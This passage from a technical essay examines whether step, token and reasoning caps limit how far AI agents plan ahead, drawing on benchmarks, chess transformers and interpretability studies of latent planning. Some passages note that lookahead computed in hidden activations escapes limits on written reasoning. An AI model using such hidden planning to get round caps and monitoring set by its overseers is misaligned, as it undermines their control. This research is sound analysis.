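They also measured how often replanning changed the next question. In the murder mysteries, every model changed its next question more than 90% of the time, although some of these changes may only be new wording. The letter puzzles require the second-to-last letter of each of four words, which gives the model an obvious order to work in. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, changed its next question in 33% of cases after the first answer, but in only 8%, 6% and 5% after the next three. When the task had a clear procedure, each new plan mostly continued the old one, which is consistent with the principle of optimality.

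In ReHoPER, the new information at each step is the model's own answer, so if that answer is wrong, every later plan may rest on the same mistake. By contrast, an agent that acts, such as by running a command, gets its observation from outside the model, which gives it a better chance of discovering a mistake.

### How long an agent follows a bad plan

Suppose the agent moving the shop's website writes a plan of 20 commands, and the third fails to create a folder that all the later commands need. If the agent runs the whole plan before looking at the results, it runs 17 more commands that can't work. If it reconsiders every five commands, it runs two more. If it reconsiders after every command, it can fix the folder immediately. In general, an agent that reconsiders after every *K* actions follows an outdated plan for at most *K* actions before it can change the plan.

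The agent may miss that chance because the output doesn't reveal that anything went wrong, or because the model ignores the error, as Gemini-3-Flash did when it repeated failed searches. Replanning also comes too late if the mistake can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of the customer database.

Committing to only one action at a time doesn't limit how far ahead an agent looks or how distant a consequence can affect its choice. The agent might renew a security certificate today to prepare for a December sale, read the result, and choose its next command for the same reason. If its long-term plan still looks best after every observation, it can follow that plan for the whole run.

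## Caps on steps and on total tokens in a run

A step cap ends a run after a set number of actions or model calls, and a cap on total tokens ends it after a set amount of text. Both limit how much an agent can do, but they can change how far ahead it plans only if it has information about them. Neither limits how long the effects of its actions last.

### Limits in use

In the original ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues allowed at most seven steps for each HotpotQA question and five for each claim in FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, because more steps didn't improve accuracy. Of the runs with correct answers, only 0.84% took all seven steps on HotpotQA and 1.33% took all five on FEVER.

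In one version of the method, when an agent ran out of steps, the program sampled several chains of thought that used only the model's own knowledge, without Wikipedia, and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy from 27.4% to 35.1% on HotpotQA and from 60.9% to 62.0% on FEVER. Both results were slightly better than those from sampling alone, so reaching the cap was a useful sign that the agent was stuck.

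Developers now often build agents with toolkits that supply the loop and its limits. In these toolkits, a turn is one model response and the tool calls it requests. OpenAI's *Running agents*, the guide to its JavaScript toolkit, lists a default of ten turns and calls it a "safety limit". OpenAI later added a setting to turn the limit off. Anthropic applies no limit by default but recommends a budget for agents in production, because open-ended requests such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time.

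| Limit | What it counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cap, Anthropic | Turns | No limit | The run ends with an error and no final answer |
| Spending cap, Anthropic | Cost in dollars, including any helper agents | No limit | The current response finishes, then the run ends with an error |
| Turn cap, OpenAI | Turns | 10 | The run ends with an error |

Token caps are harder to compare, because toolkits count tokens differently. Strands Agents, another toolkit, can cap a run's total input and output tokens, and it counts the earlier conversation again each time the harness resends it to the model. If an agent adds 1,000 tokens on each of 60 turns, the final conversation is 60,000 tokens long, but this count reaches 1.83 million.

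Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a limit that counts each token once. A developer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for the whole loop, including the model's thinking, tool calls, tool results and answers. The model receives a countdown as it works. In Anthropic's example, a model checks the security of a code repository with a budget of 100,000 tokens. It writes 5,000 tokens and has 95,000 left. It then reads a 2,800-token result and writes another 4,000, which leaves 88,200. After a second result of 1,200 tokens and a final report of 6,000, it has 81,000 left.

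### Hard caps, known caps and pauses

Turn caps are hard limits that the harness enforces whatever the model does. Anthropic calls a task budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it if stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm than finishing. Developers who need a firm limit on output can combine it with max_tokens, which sets a hard limit on each response. The harness also enforces the spending cap, but a run can go slightly over it because the cost of a response is known only after the model has produced it.

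Whether the agent knows about the cap matters more for planning. Lowering a cap the agent doesn't know about can stop it sooner, but doesn't make it more short-sighted before then. The model's choice of action depends on its weights and context, and a cap that exists only in the harness is in neither. The agent's first 30 actions therefore have the same probabilities under an unknown cap of 30 as under an unknown cap of 300. Training under similar caps may have taught the model to work quickly, but that habit doesn't change when a developer changes the cap.

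A cap may also pause the work instead of ending it. In Anthropic's toolkit, a developer can resume a run with its full context, including the files the agent read and the analysis it wrote. With task budgets, a user message as short as "Continue" starts a new budget. OpenAI's *Running agents* for Python describes how to save a run that is waiting for a person's approval and resume it later. It also describes how to replace the error at the turn limit with a prepared answer, such as a request to narrow the task.

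*Surfer 2* (2025) is a computer-use agent, which operates ordinary programs by reading the screen, clicking and typing. On OSWorld, a test of such agents, it has a maximum of 100 steps, after which the harness clears the agent's memory but leaves the computer as it is. The agent then carries on from there. The cap limits how much history the agent keeps, but the work can continue well past 100 steps. Other agents start new runs from notes they saved to files in earlier runs.

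### What a step cap bounds

A step cap limits the number of actions in one run, but the effects of those actions can last much longer than the run. If the agent moving the shop's website has 30 steps and uses step 5 to schedule a nightly copy of the order database, that action leads to more than 1,800 copies over the next five years unless somebody cancels the job.

Even the number of actions depends on what the harness counts. In Anthropic's example of fixing failing tests, the agent makes five tool calls in three turns. An agent could also put 50 commands into a script and run it with one call. A cap on turns limits how often the agent can react to results, which is weaker than limiting what it can do.

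The step cap also doesn't limit what the agent considers when choosing an action. An agent with one action left can still think about who will maintain the site in 2029 when deciding whether to renew a certificate for one year or three. The cap rules out plans that require the agent itself to take too many later actions, but it can still choose plans that a scheduled program, another agent or the shop owner will carry out.

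### A known last step

Knowing when a run will end can change the best choice long before the end. Suppose the agent has to move hundreds of pages. It can move one page per command by hand, or spend six commands writing a script that then moves four pages per command. With *n* commands left, it can move

$$\text{by hand: } n, \qquad \text{with a script: } 4(n-6) \text{ if } n \ge 6$$

With eight commands left, the agent can move eight pages either by hand or by writing a script. With 60 left, it can move 216 pages with the script or 60 by hand. With seven left, it can move four with the script or seven by hand, so an agent that knows it has only seven should start moving pages by hand immediately. If the agent expects 60 commands but a cap it doesn't know about stops it after six, it will have written the script without moving any pages.

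An agent might also know that its run could end at any time. If the run continues with probability γ before each command, including the first, the expected number of pages is

$$\text{by hand: } \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{with a script: } 4\gamma^6\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The script is better when $4\gamma^6 > 1$, which means γ above about 0.79. At that threshold the average run lasts only about four commands, too short to finish the script, but the occasional long run makes up for the others. The possibility of stopping has the same effect as a discount on later rewards.

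A known last step reduces the value of preparations that only the agent's own later commands can use, but not the value of actions that keep working by themselves. An agent responsible for the December sale has as much reason to set up automatic certificate renewal on its last command as on its first, and perhaps more, since it can't come back to renew the certificate by hand.

Anthropic's countdown gives a model such a last step, though an approximate one. According to Anthropic, the model uses the countdown to decide what to do first and to finish in an orderly way, for example by reporting its progress. Anthropic also says the model's adaptive thinking gets shorter as the budget runs down. A researcher could test whether the budget changes how an agent plans by giving it the page-moving task with budgets of 20,000 and 200,000 tokens and comparing how often it begins with a script.

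### Success at different step limits

On long web tasks, the step limit can decide much of the score. Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseys*, tested agents on 200 tasks on the live internet, such as planning a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums. A task counts as complete only if the agent meets every requirement on a list, which has six items on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better with more steps:

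| Step limit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44.5% |
| 120 | 50.5% |
| 150 | 59.5% |
| 180 | 67.0% |
| 200 | 76.5% |

The agent completed 64 more tasks with a 200-step limit than with a 100-step limit, and the gains showed no sign of slowing. Under the 100-step limit, it used 81.3 steps on average, so the limit probably cut off many runs that were making progress.

Other agents leave most of their steps unused. *OS-Symphony* (2026) introduces a computer-use agent for OSWorld. Most of its runs ended within 15 steps, whether they succeeded or failed, even though tests usually allow 50 or 100. The agent tended to stop early because it was confident it had finished. Raising the limit does little for such an agent unless something also makes it check its work. *Surfer 2* imposes a minimum of 15 steps on OSWorld for a similar reason.

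Extra steps also don't help if the agent can't do the task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long professional workflows with a 500-step limit. Agents that complete 79–83% of the tasks in the original OSWorld succeed about a tenth as often on the new ones, although they often complete parts of a task. More turns didn't lead to more completed tasks, and the agents that achieved the most per turn did so by combining several actions in one turn.

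Published scores are a poor guide to the effect of a limit because newer models usually get higher limits. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) lists OSWorld scores of about 11% for GPT-4o with 15 steps, 41.4% for Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 with 50 steps, and 40.3% for UI-TARS-1.5 with 100 steps. Only tests like the one in *Odysseys*, which uses the same model and tasks at every limit, separate the effect of the step limit from that of the model's ability.

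### Success at different token budgets

For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran security tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security company Irregular ran its own with up to 1,000 turns. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did.

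AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, in two simulated networks. Scores rose with the logarithm of the token budget and didn't level off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved scores by up to 59%.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to seven benchmarks, with caps between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. Larger budgets helped considerably on tests of software work, advanced maths and expert knowledge. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that every model's score levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running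 code.

Some of the gain comes from other features of the tests. McFadyen and colleagues shortened the agent's history whenever it got too long, and in the main experiment they let agents submit up to 999 answers. In one version, they told the agent after each submission whether it was right, which real users usually can't do. In the main experiment, they kept the thinking budget at 16,000 tokens per model call, so the extra tokens didn't raise the limit on how long the model could think before any one action.

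The comparison also shows why a lower score under a token cap needn't mean shorter foresight. McFadyen and colleagues plot success against the tokens an agent has used so far, so the scores at 1 million and 10 million tokens come from the same runs. The agents planned the same way in both cases but had more tokens to finish the task at 10 million. However, McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve can level off because of a turn cap or time limit, even when more tokens would have helped.

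A token cap affects the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that a skilled person would need about 20 hours for one of its simulated network tasks, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Across AISI's narrower security tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated time horizon of leading models from about two hours to 14 hours. These horizons are based on an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than METR's 50%.

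A token cap that would stop one model halfway through a task may have almost no effect on a more capable successor. In May 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow set with only 2.5 million tokens.

### The limit set by errors

Mistakes can limit how long a task an agent finishes even if it has unlimited steps. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It completes *t* steps without an error with probability $p^t$. The number of steps *H* at which its chance of success falls to *s* is

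$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a few levels of accuracy, this gives approximately:

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of no error | Steps with a 90% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Making errors ten times rarer lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long. An agent with 99% accuracy per step would finish a 300-step task 5% of the time, and raising its step cap from 300 to 3,000 wouldn't help. Improving its accuracy to 99.9% would raise its chance to 74%, even if it planned no further ahead.

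Agents can often repair their mistakes, which makes these figures too pessimistic for much ordinary work. If an agent with 99% accuracy notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, ignoring the steps the repairs take. Extra steps don't help with mistakes that can't be undone, but the chance to repair errors may be one reason larger budgets help so much in coding, where a failed test exposes an error and the agent can try again.

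### Errors with the plan supplied

In practice, the error rate can also rise during a run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured this with a task that requires no planning. The model has a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 45 and "river" is −12, the total after both is 33. The words are effectively the plan and the dictionary provides all the knowledge the model needs, so any mistakes are in execution.

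Sinha and colleagues first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models without letting them reason in writing. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although the task was no harder to plan.

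Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With a completely correct history, smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, so the length of the context was part of the problem. The largest models had almost perfect accuracy with a correct history, but they too made more mistakes as the share of errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

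Turning on thinking removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the context also helped models without thinking, so clearing an agent's memory, as *Surfer 2* does after 100 steps, might sometimes prevent errors from building up.

Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models longer and longer lists of words to add up in a single turn, and recorded the longest list each could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six words. With thinking, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are all 2025 models, so current ones may handle much longer lists.

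Adding numbers is far simpler than an agent's usual work. The model has no choice of actions and gets no credit for correcting an error later. Sinha and colleagues did find self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including ALFWorld. They also think the Tower of Hanoi failures in the Apple experiment were due to execution, since the models followed a correct plan for many moves before going wrong. Errors that build up during a run could explain part of this, but not why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong earlier on a larger puzzle.

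A limit on thinking could therefore make an agent fail at long tasks even when it has a complete plan. To distinguish poor execution from short foresight, a researcher could run the capped agent twice, once with only the goal and once with the goal and a correct plan. If the plan brings the success rate most of the way back to its uncapped level, the cap was probably interfering with planning. If the agent still fails with the plan, it is mainly having trouble carrying out the steps.

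## Foresight that is never written out: learned knowledge and hidden planning

An agent can take a distant consequence into account without writing anything about it. If it does, the argument that caps shorten foresight fails, because its second premise is that later consequences influence an action only when the agent explicitly works them out. Training may have taught the model which actions usually turn out well, so it doesn't need to look ahead. Or the network may do hidden planning, working out future steps in its activations. In the experiments so far, learned knowledge can help an agent account for consequences years away but works poorly in unfamiliar situations, while hidden planning works in unfamiliar situations but covers only a few steps.

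### Storing the results of earlier planning

Suppose an agent has to add a column to the shop's order database. A backup takes five minutes. One change in 200 corrupts the data, and without a backup the repair takes 40 hours. A backup is worth making because it saves an average of 12 minutes of repair per change (2,400 minutes divided by 200), more than the five minutes it takes. An administrator could do this calculation, but most probably learned to make backups from a colleague or after losing data.

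A language model can learn the same habit from the manuals, command histories and forum posts that administrators write. The risk of corruption influenced those administrators, and their text shaped the model's weights, so a limit on thinking tokens won't remove the habit.

To refute the premise, the agent must also respond to new information about the consequence, since a habit like always opening door B isn't enough. Suppose the user mentions that the database is a copy she will delete tonight, so a backup would be useless. Or suppose the disk is so full that a backup would stop the shop from taking orders. If the agent skips the backup in both cases without any written reasoning, it has learned some connection between the backup and its purpose.

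### Chess without search

Chess gives the clearest example of a network that stores the results of planning. An engine such as Stockfish finds good moves by searching far ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had Stockfish 16 evaluate positions and legal moves from 10 million games, which gave them 15 billion data points. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the results. In one version, the network estimates the value of each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate:

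$$a^* = \arg\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a), \qquad \hat{Q}(s,a) \approx Q_{\text{Stockfish}}(s,a)$$

Here *s* is the position, *a* is a move, $Q_{\text{Stockfish}}$ is the value that the engine found by searching, and $\hat{Q}$ is the network's estimate of that value. This is the greedy rule that Wang and colleagues criticised, except that the score now reflects what happens many moves later. "Amortized" in the title means that the search is done for training, after which the network can use the results repeatedly.

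The program reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the chess site Lichess without any explicit search. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because games quickly reach positions nobody has played before. It was still weaker than a perfect copy of Stockfish would be, and Ruoss and colleagues describe such a copy as out of reach for now.

Such a network can also change its move when a later consequence changes. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a position in which another chess transformer, CF-240M, advances a pawn to b4 to trap a white rook on b3. The trap works because a white pawn on b2 blocks the rook's later retreat. When the b2 pawn is absent, the network chooses a different move. This comparison is close to a sensitivity test, but it is a single, hand-picked example.

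The example doesn't show whether CF-240M recognises a trapped rook as a familiar pattern or works out the rook's escape in its activations. The second is realistic, since *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites evidence of learned lookahead from inside a chess network.

### Positions that nobody plays

If a model relies on stored foresight, it should do worse when a situation is new or when the usual consequence no longer follows. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested the effect of novelty on general-purpose language models with three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained positions that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. They created the second by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and leaving out any position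 in the database. For the third, they put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model had to name the best move, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Stockfish then measured, in pawns, how much worse the chosen move was than the best one. An illegal move counted as the maximum loss of ten pawns.

| | Well-known positions | After random moves | Random placement |
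|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss in pawns | 0.14 | 2.07 | 7.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss in pawns | 0.35 | 4.34 | 8.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Both models played well in positions that were probably in their training data and very badly in the random ones. Much of the decline came from illegal moves, such as moving a bishop like a knight, which a player can avoid without looking ahead. Some of it also came from answers that weren't valid chess notation. These were 14.4% of Claude's answers across the three sets, and nearly half of the moves that Pleiss and colleagues counted as illegal. But OpenAI's models also got worse at choosing among legal moves. When Pleiss and colleagues looked only at legal moves in the random positions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning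 did no better than a player who picks legal moves at random.

Their results for GPT-5 suggest that limiting reasoning does the most damage in unfamiliar positions. Going from minimal to moderate reasoning reduced the average loss per move from about 0.5 pawns to 0.1 in well-known positions, and from about 8.5 to 3.0 in random ones. The model also wrote about 17,000 tokens for each random position, five times as many as for a well-known one. Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that the relative improvement was smaller in random positions, and suspect that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. The absolute figures are more useful to a developer considering a cap, because cutting reasoning back to minimal would increase this model's loss by less than half a pawn per move in familiar positions but by more than five pawns in unfamiliar ones.

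Unfamiliarity may not be the only cause. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that a random position can also be tactically harder than a standard opening. The experiment also kept the rules of chess the same, so it didn't test what happens when a familiar action has the opposite consequence. A further experiment could give a model well-known positions and tell it that the player who gets checkmated wins. A model that relied on stored values would keep attacking the enemy king. The full disk would test the same thing in a coding agent, provided the agent couldn't reason about it in writing.

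### Words chosen in advance

Researchers have to alter a model's activations as well as watch its behaviour to find hidden planning. Hanna and Ameisen did this for the choice between "a" and "an" in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They gave prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is" to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The right article is "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest wrote "a" every time.

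Hanna and Ameisen broke the models' activations down into features, patterns that each respond to roughly one concept. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching such features off led the models to make more mistakes on "an" words, and amplifying them in cases the models had got wrong greatly improved performance. Neither change had much effect on "a" words, perhaps because "a" is far more common and a model can write it by default.

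Hanna and Ameisen define planning as representing a later word in a way that both causes the model to write that word and shapes the text in between so that the word fits. They looked for both effects in rhyming couplets by suppressing the rhyme at the end of the first line and boosting a different one. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had. In a minority of couplets, the models did seem to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

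Ma and Rui tested larger models on the same kind of task and found that a model can hold information about the future without using it. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a simple classifier they trained could read the coming rhyme well from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the rhyming word. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, 63% of the completions switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because these models instead drew the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they needed it. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast between the models is very large.

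Models can also solve the same task in different ways. Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, planned the word "rabbit" before it wrote the second line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which ended its line with "a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" influenced the output only when the model reached that word, so the model apparently improvised the rhyme.

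The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It wrote a comma after the name of the list and, eight tokens later, the index 1, which selects the second element. A feature for "1" was already active before the comma, and the comma depended on it. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

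### The star-graph test

Eight tokens may be only one step of a plan. To count steps, researchers need a task in which each one is necessary and nothing learned in training gives the answer away. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star graphs, which consist of several equally long branches leading out from a central node. A small one has these six links, in random order:

2–7, 5–1, 4–9, 1–8, 9–2, 4–5

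The model has to get from node 4 to node 7, and its answer must be only the first node on the way. Nodes 9 and 5 both link to node 4, and the model can't tell from the nodes themselves which one is right. The easiest method is to trace the path backwards. Node 7 links to 2, node 2 links to 9, and node 9 links to 4, so the answer is 9. This takes three steps, and the model has to answer immediately, without writing any of them down.

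The task also tests whether a model's first choice depends on the target. If the target changes from 7 to 8, the links stay the same but the correct first node becomes 5. A model that gets both right has changed its first choice because of a target three steps away.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis gave every graph new random numbers, so a model couldn't memorise the answers. During training, each model saw graphs of only one depth and received feedback only on its final answer. They started at a depth of three steps and increased it until the model failed.

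| Model | How it learned the task | Deepest problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) for GPT-5.4, so Xu, Jettkant and Ruis put worked examples in the prompt instead. Without examples, GPT-5.4 reached five steps.

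"Solved" is a generous term here. With *k* branches, a model that picks a neighbour of the start at random is right 1/*k* of the time, so the researchers used a score that corrects for guessing:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

A depth counted as solved if the model clearly beat chance with at least one number of branches. At six steps, GPT-5.4 had a skill of 0.66 with two branches (83% accuracy) and 0.36 with ten (about 42%). At five steps, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect with four or five branches but no better than chance with two, three or ten. GPT-4o failed only with four branches.

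How the small transformer learned helps explain this patchiness. It first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which is no better than guessing. If it then succeeded, its accuracy jumped from chance to nearly perfect. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis think the model has to find the whole method at once, because getting two of four steps right brings no reward. Whether it finds the method may depend partly on luck.

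Several other results from Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also suggest that finding the method is harder than using it. Models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but the method that models learned on five-step problems worked above chance on problems of up to eight steps. A small transformer that failed at four steps did no better with 32 layers than with eight. When they taught a model to write out the path backwards, it solved problems of 20 steps, the longest they tried, after only 20 training updates. After they gradually removed the written steps from the small transformer's training, it solved six-step problems with two branches without writing anything.

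The practical limit for a current model may be higher than the table suggests, because GPT-4o had only 100 training examples, compared with 2,000 to 10,000 for the Qwen models, and prompting GPT-5.4 with examples may reveal less of its ability than fine-tuning would. But the premise is still false as stated, because a consequence seven steps away influenced GPT-5.4's choice when it had written no lookahead.

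### How training could raise the ceiling

Models can learn to search much deeper without writing out the steps if their training includes easy problems as well as hard ones. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained transformers on graphs of mixed difficulty. According to Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, even small models trained this way looked at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in a single forward pass. A model that has learned to take three steps can learn to take four by applying the same operation once more.

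Saparov and colleagues also found how their model searched. For each node, the model stored the set of other nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets. If A could reach B, for example, merging added the nodes B could reach to A's set. With perfect merging, the distance covered doubles with each layer, from one step to two, then four, then eight. A few layers can therefore search much further than they could by taking one step per layer.

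A theoretical result gives some idea of how far this can go. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that for any number of layers *k* from three upwards, there is a transformer with a lookahead of

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. With eight layers, that is 33 steps. The proof uses a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, and the existence of such a network doesn't mean that ordinary training would find it. Still, the eight-layer transformer that couldn't learn a fourth step probably had enough layers for many more.

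Saparov and colleagues found that their models had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and that making the models bigger didn't help. Their models struggled on larger graphs even when allowed to write out intermediate steps, unlike the models that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis taught to trace a branch backwards. A star graph has only one way back from the target, but on a more tangled graph a model has to choose among routes even when it can write out its steps.

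Ordinary language-model training probably resembles the mixed training more than the fixed-depth training, since text contains chains of reasoning of every length. The failures at six steps are therefore weak evidence about what pretraining can teach. GPT-5.4's seven steps are better evidence because they measure what a model could do after all its training, at least on a task it learned from a few examples.

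Changing how the network computes might raise the ceiling further. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, developed latent-lookahead training, in which a model pauses at certain points before writing the next token and feeds its hidden states back into its context several times, without turning them into words. The model is trained so that the first of these hidden states predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after that, and so on. The hidden states can also influence each other, so information about a later token can change the prediction for the first.

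A small Sudoku shows why this might help. The first empty square could take a 1 or a 3, but a later square can only take a 3, and that leaves 1 for the first. A model that writes squares in order has to know this before it writes anything. Noci and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with a model that had extra blank tokens to compute with but no training to look ahead:

| Method | 4 × 4 Sudoku | 9 × 9 Sudoku | ProsQA (logic questions) | Mazes |
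|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.0% | 12.5% | 80.5% | 18.5% |
| Extra blank tokens | 86.0% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 19.5% |
| Latent lookahead | 93.5% | 35.5% | 91.8% | 21.5% |

On the full-size Sudoku, extra tokens alone made no difference, so the gain must come from how the model used them. In the mazes, the gain was small. If developers used a method like this in an agent, a limit on written reasoning would not cover some of the agent's lookahead unless it also counted the hidden states.

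### What a model has settled before it reasons

If a model worked out the whole solution before it started to write, a cap on its chain of thought would cut off only the explanation. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this by training classifiers to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the length of the reasoning from a model's activations. They used 12 sets of questions and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks.

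In one task, the model had to decide whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Until the model had counted the last digit, the classifier predicted the answer no better than chance, at about 50%. Its accuracy then jumped to 97% for the smaller model and 94% for Qwen3-32B. On general-knowledge questions, the activations contained some information about the answer from the start, but predictions based on it were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply without reasoning.

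The other two measures also suggested short foresight. For the smaller model, the classifier's top five guesses included the actual token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy declined for later tokens, except in tasks with a repetitive format. The early activations predicted the length of the reasoning well only when it depended on something obvious, such as the length of the list.

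This is good evidence that the models hadn't solved these problems before they began writing, but weaker evidence that they had no plan. Xu, Yu and colleagues measured whether a model could foresee the result, and a plan doesn't require that. Someone about to add up a long column of figures knows the steps but not the total. A model might likewise have planned to count the digits one by one without knowing the final count.

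### Three minutes without writing

Star graphs deliberately exclude learned knowledge, but an agent at work can combine that knowledge with whatever it computes in its activations. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors measured how much models can do with both when they can't reason in writing. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included maths, programming and tool use. Prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped the models from writing out their reasoning before they answered. The researchers then estimated each model's 50% time horizon in human working time, as METR does.

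For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. The figure has doubled roughly every year since 2019, although the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continued, models would reach about seven minutes in 2028 and 25 minutes in 2030.

Ward and colleagues also measured a question's difficulty by how many reasoning tokens o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, needed to answer it. With no written reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions for which o3-mini needed at least about 1,500 tokens. A 1,500-token cap that held back the older model would therefore restrict a newer one less, because the newer model can do some of the same work without writing it out. This compares averages, so the newer model may still fail any particular question.

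The three minutes are a rough estimate. Ward and colleagues had measured human times for only some of the questions and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. An earlier study of maths problems by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, relied on a model's estimates for all of them. Some of Ward and colleagues' questions test factual recall, so part of the score reflects memory, but reasoning models don't normally answer without reasoning first, which may make the estimate too low. The measurement also can't separate learned knowledge from hidden planning, because a model might answer correctly through either or both.

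### Steps are not a unit of time

Three minutes of human work can decide something that matters for years, such as whether to sign a one-year or a three-year hosting contract.

A ceiling of seven graph steps doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time either. In a star graph, a step is one link. An agent working on the shop's website might reason that if it renews the domain for only one year, the name will expire next October, so customers won't be able to reach the shop, and next year's December sale will fail. These three links cover 14 months. A single link could be as large as "finish the project".

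A large step such as "finish the project" works as one step only if the model has learned fairly well what finishing involves and what usually follows. A short chain of steps can also end with a learned estimate of what follows, much like a controller's terminal cost. An agent that sees two steps ahead, to a site without backups, doesn't need to work out every way such a site can fail. Learned knowledge and hidden planning can therefore make up for some of each other's weaknesses, as long as the large steps are familiar.

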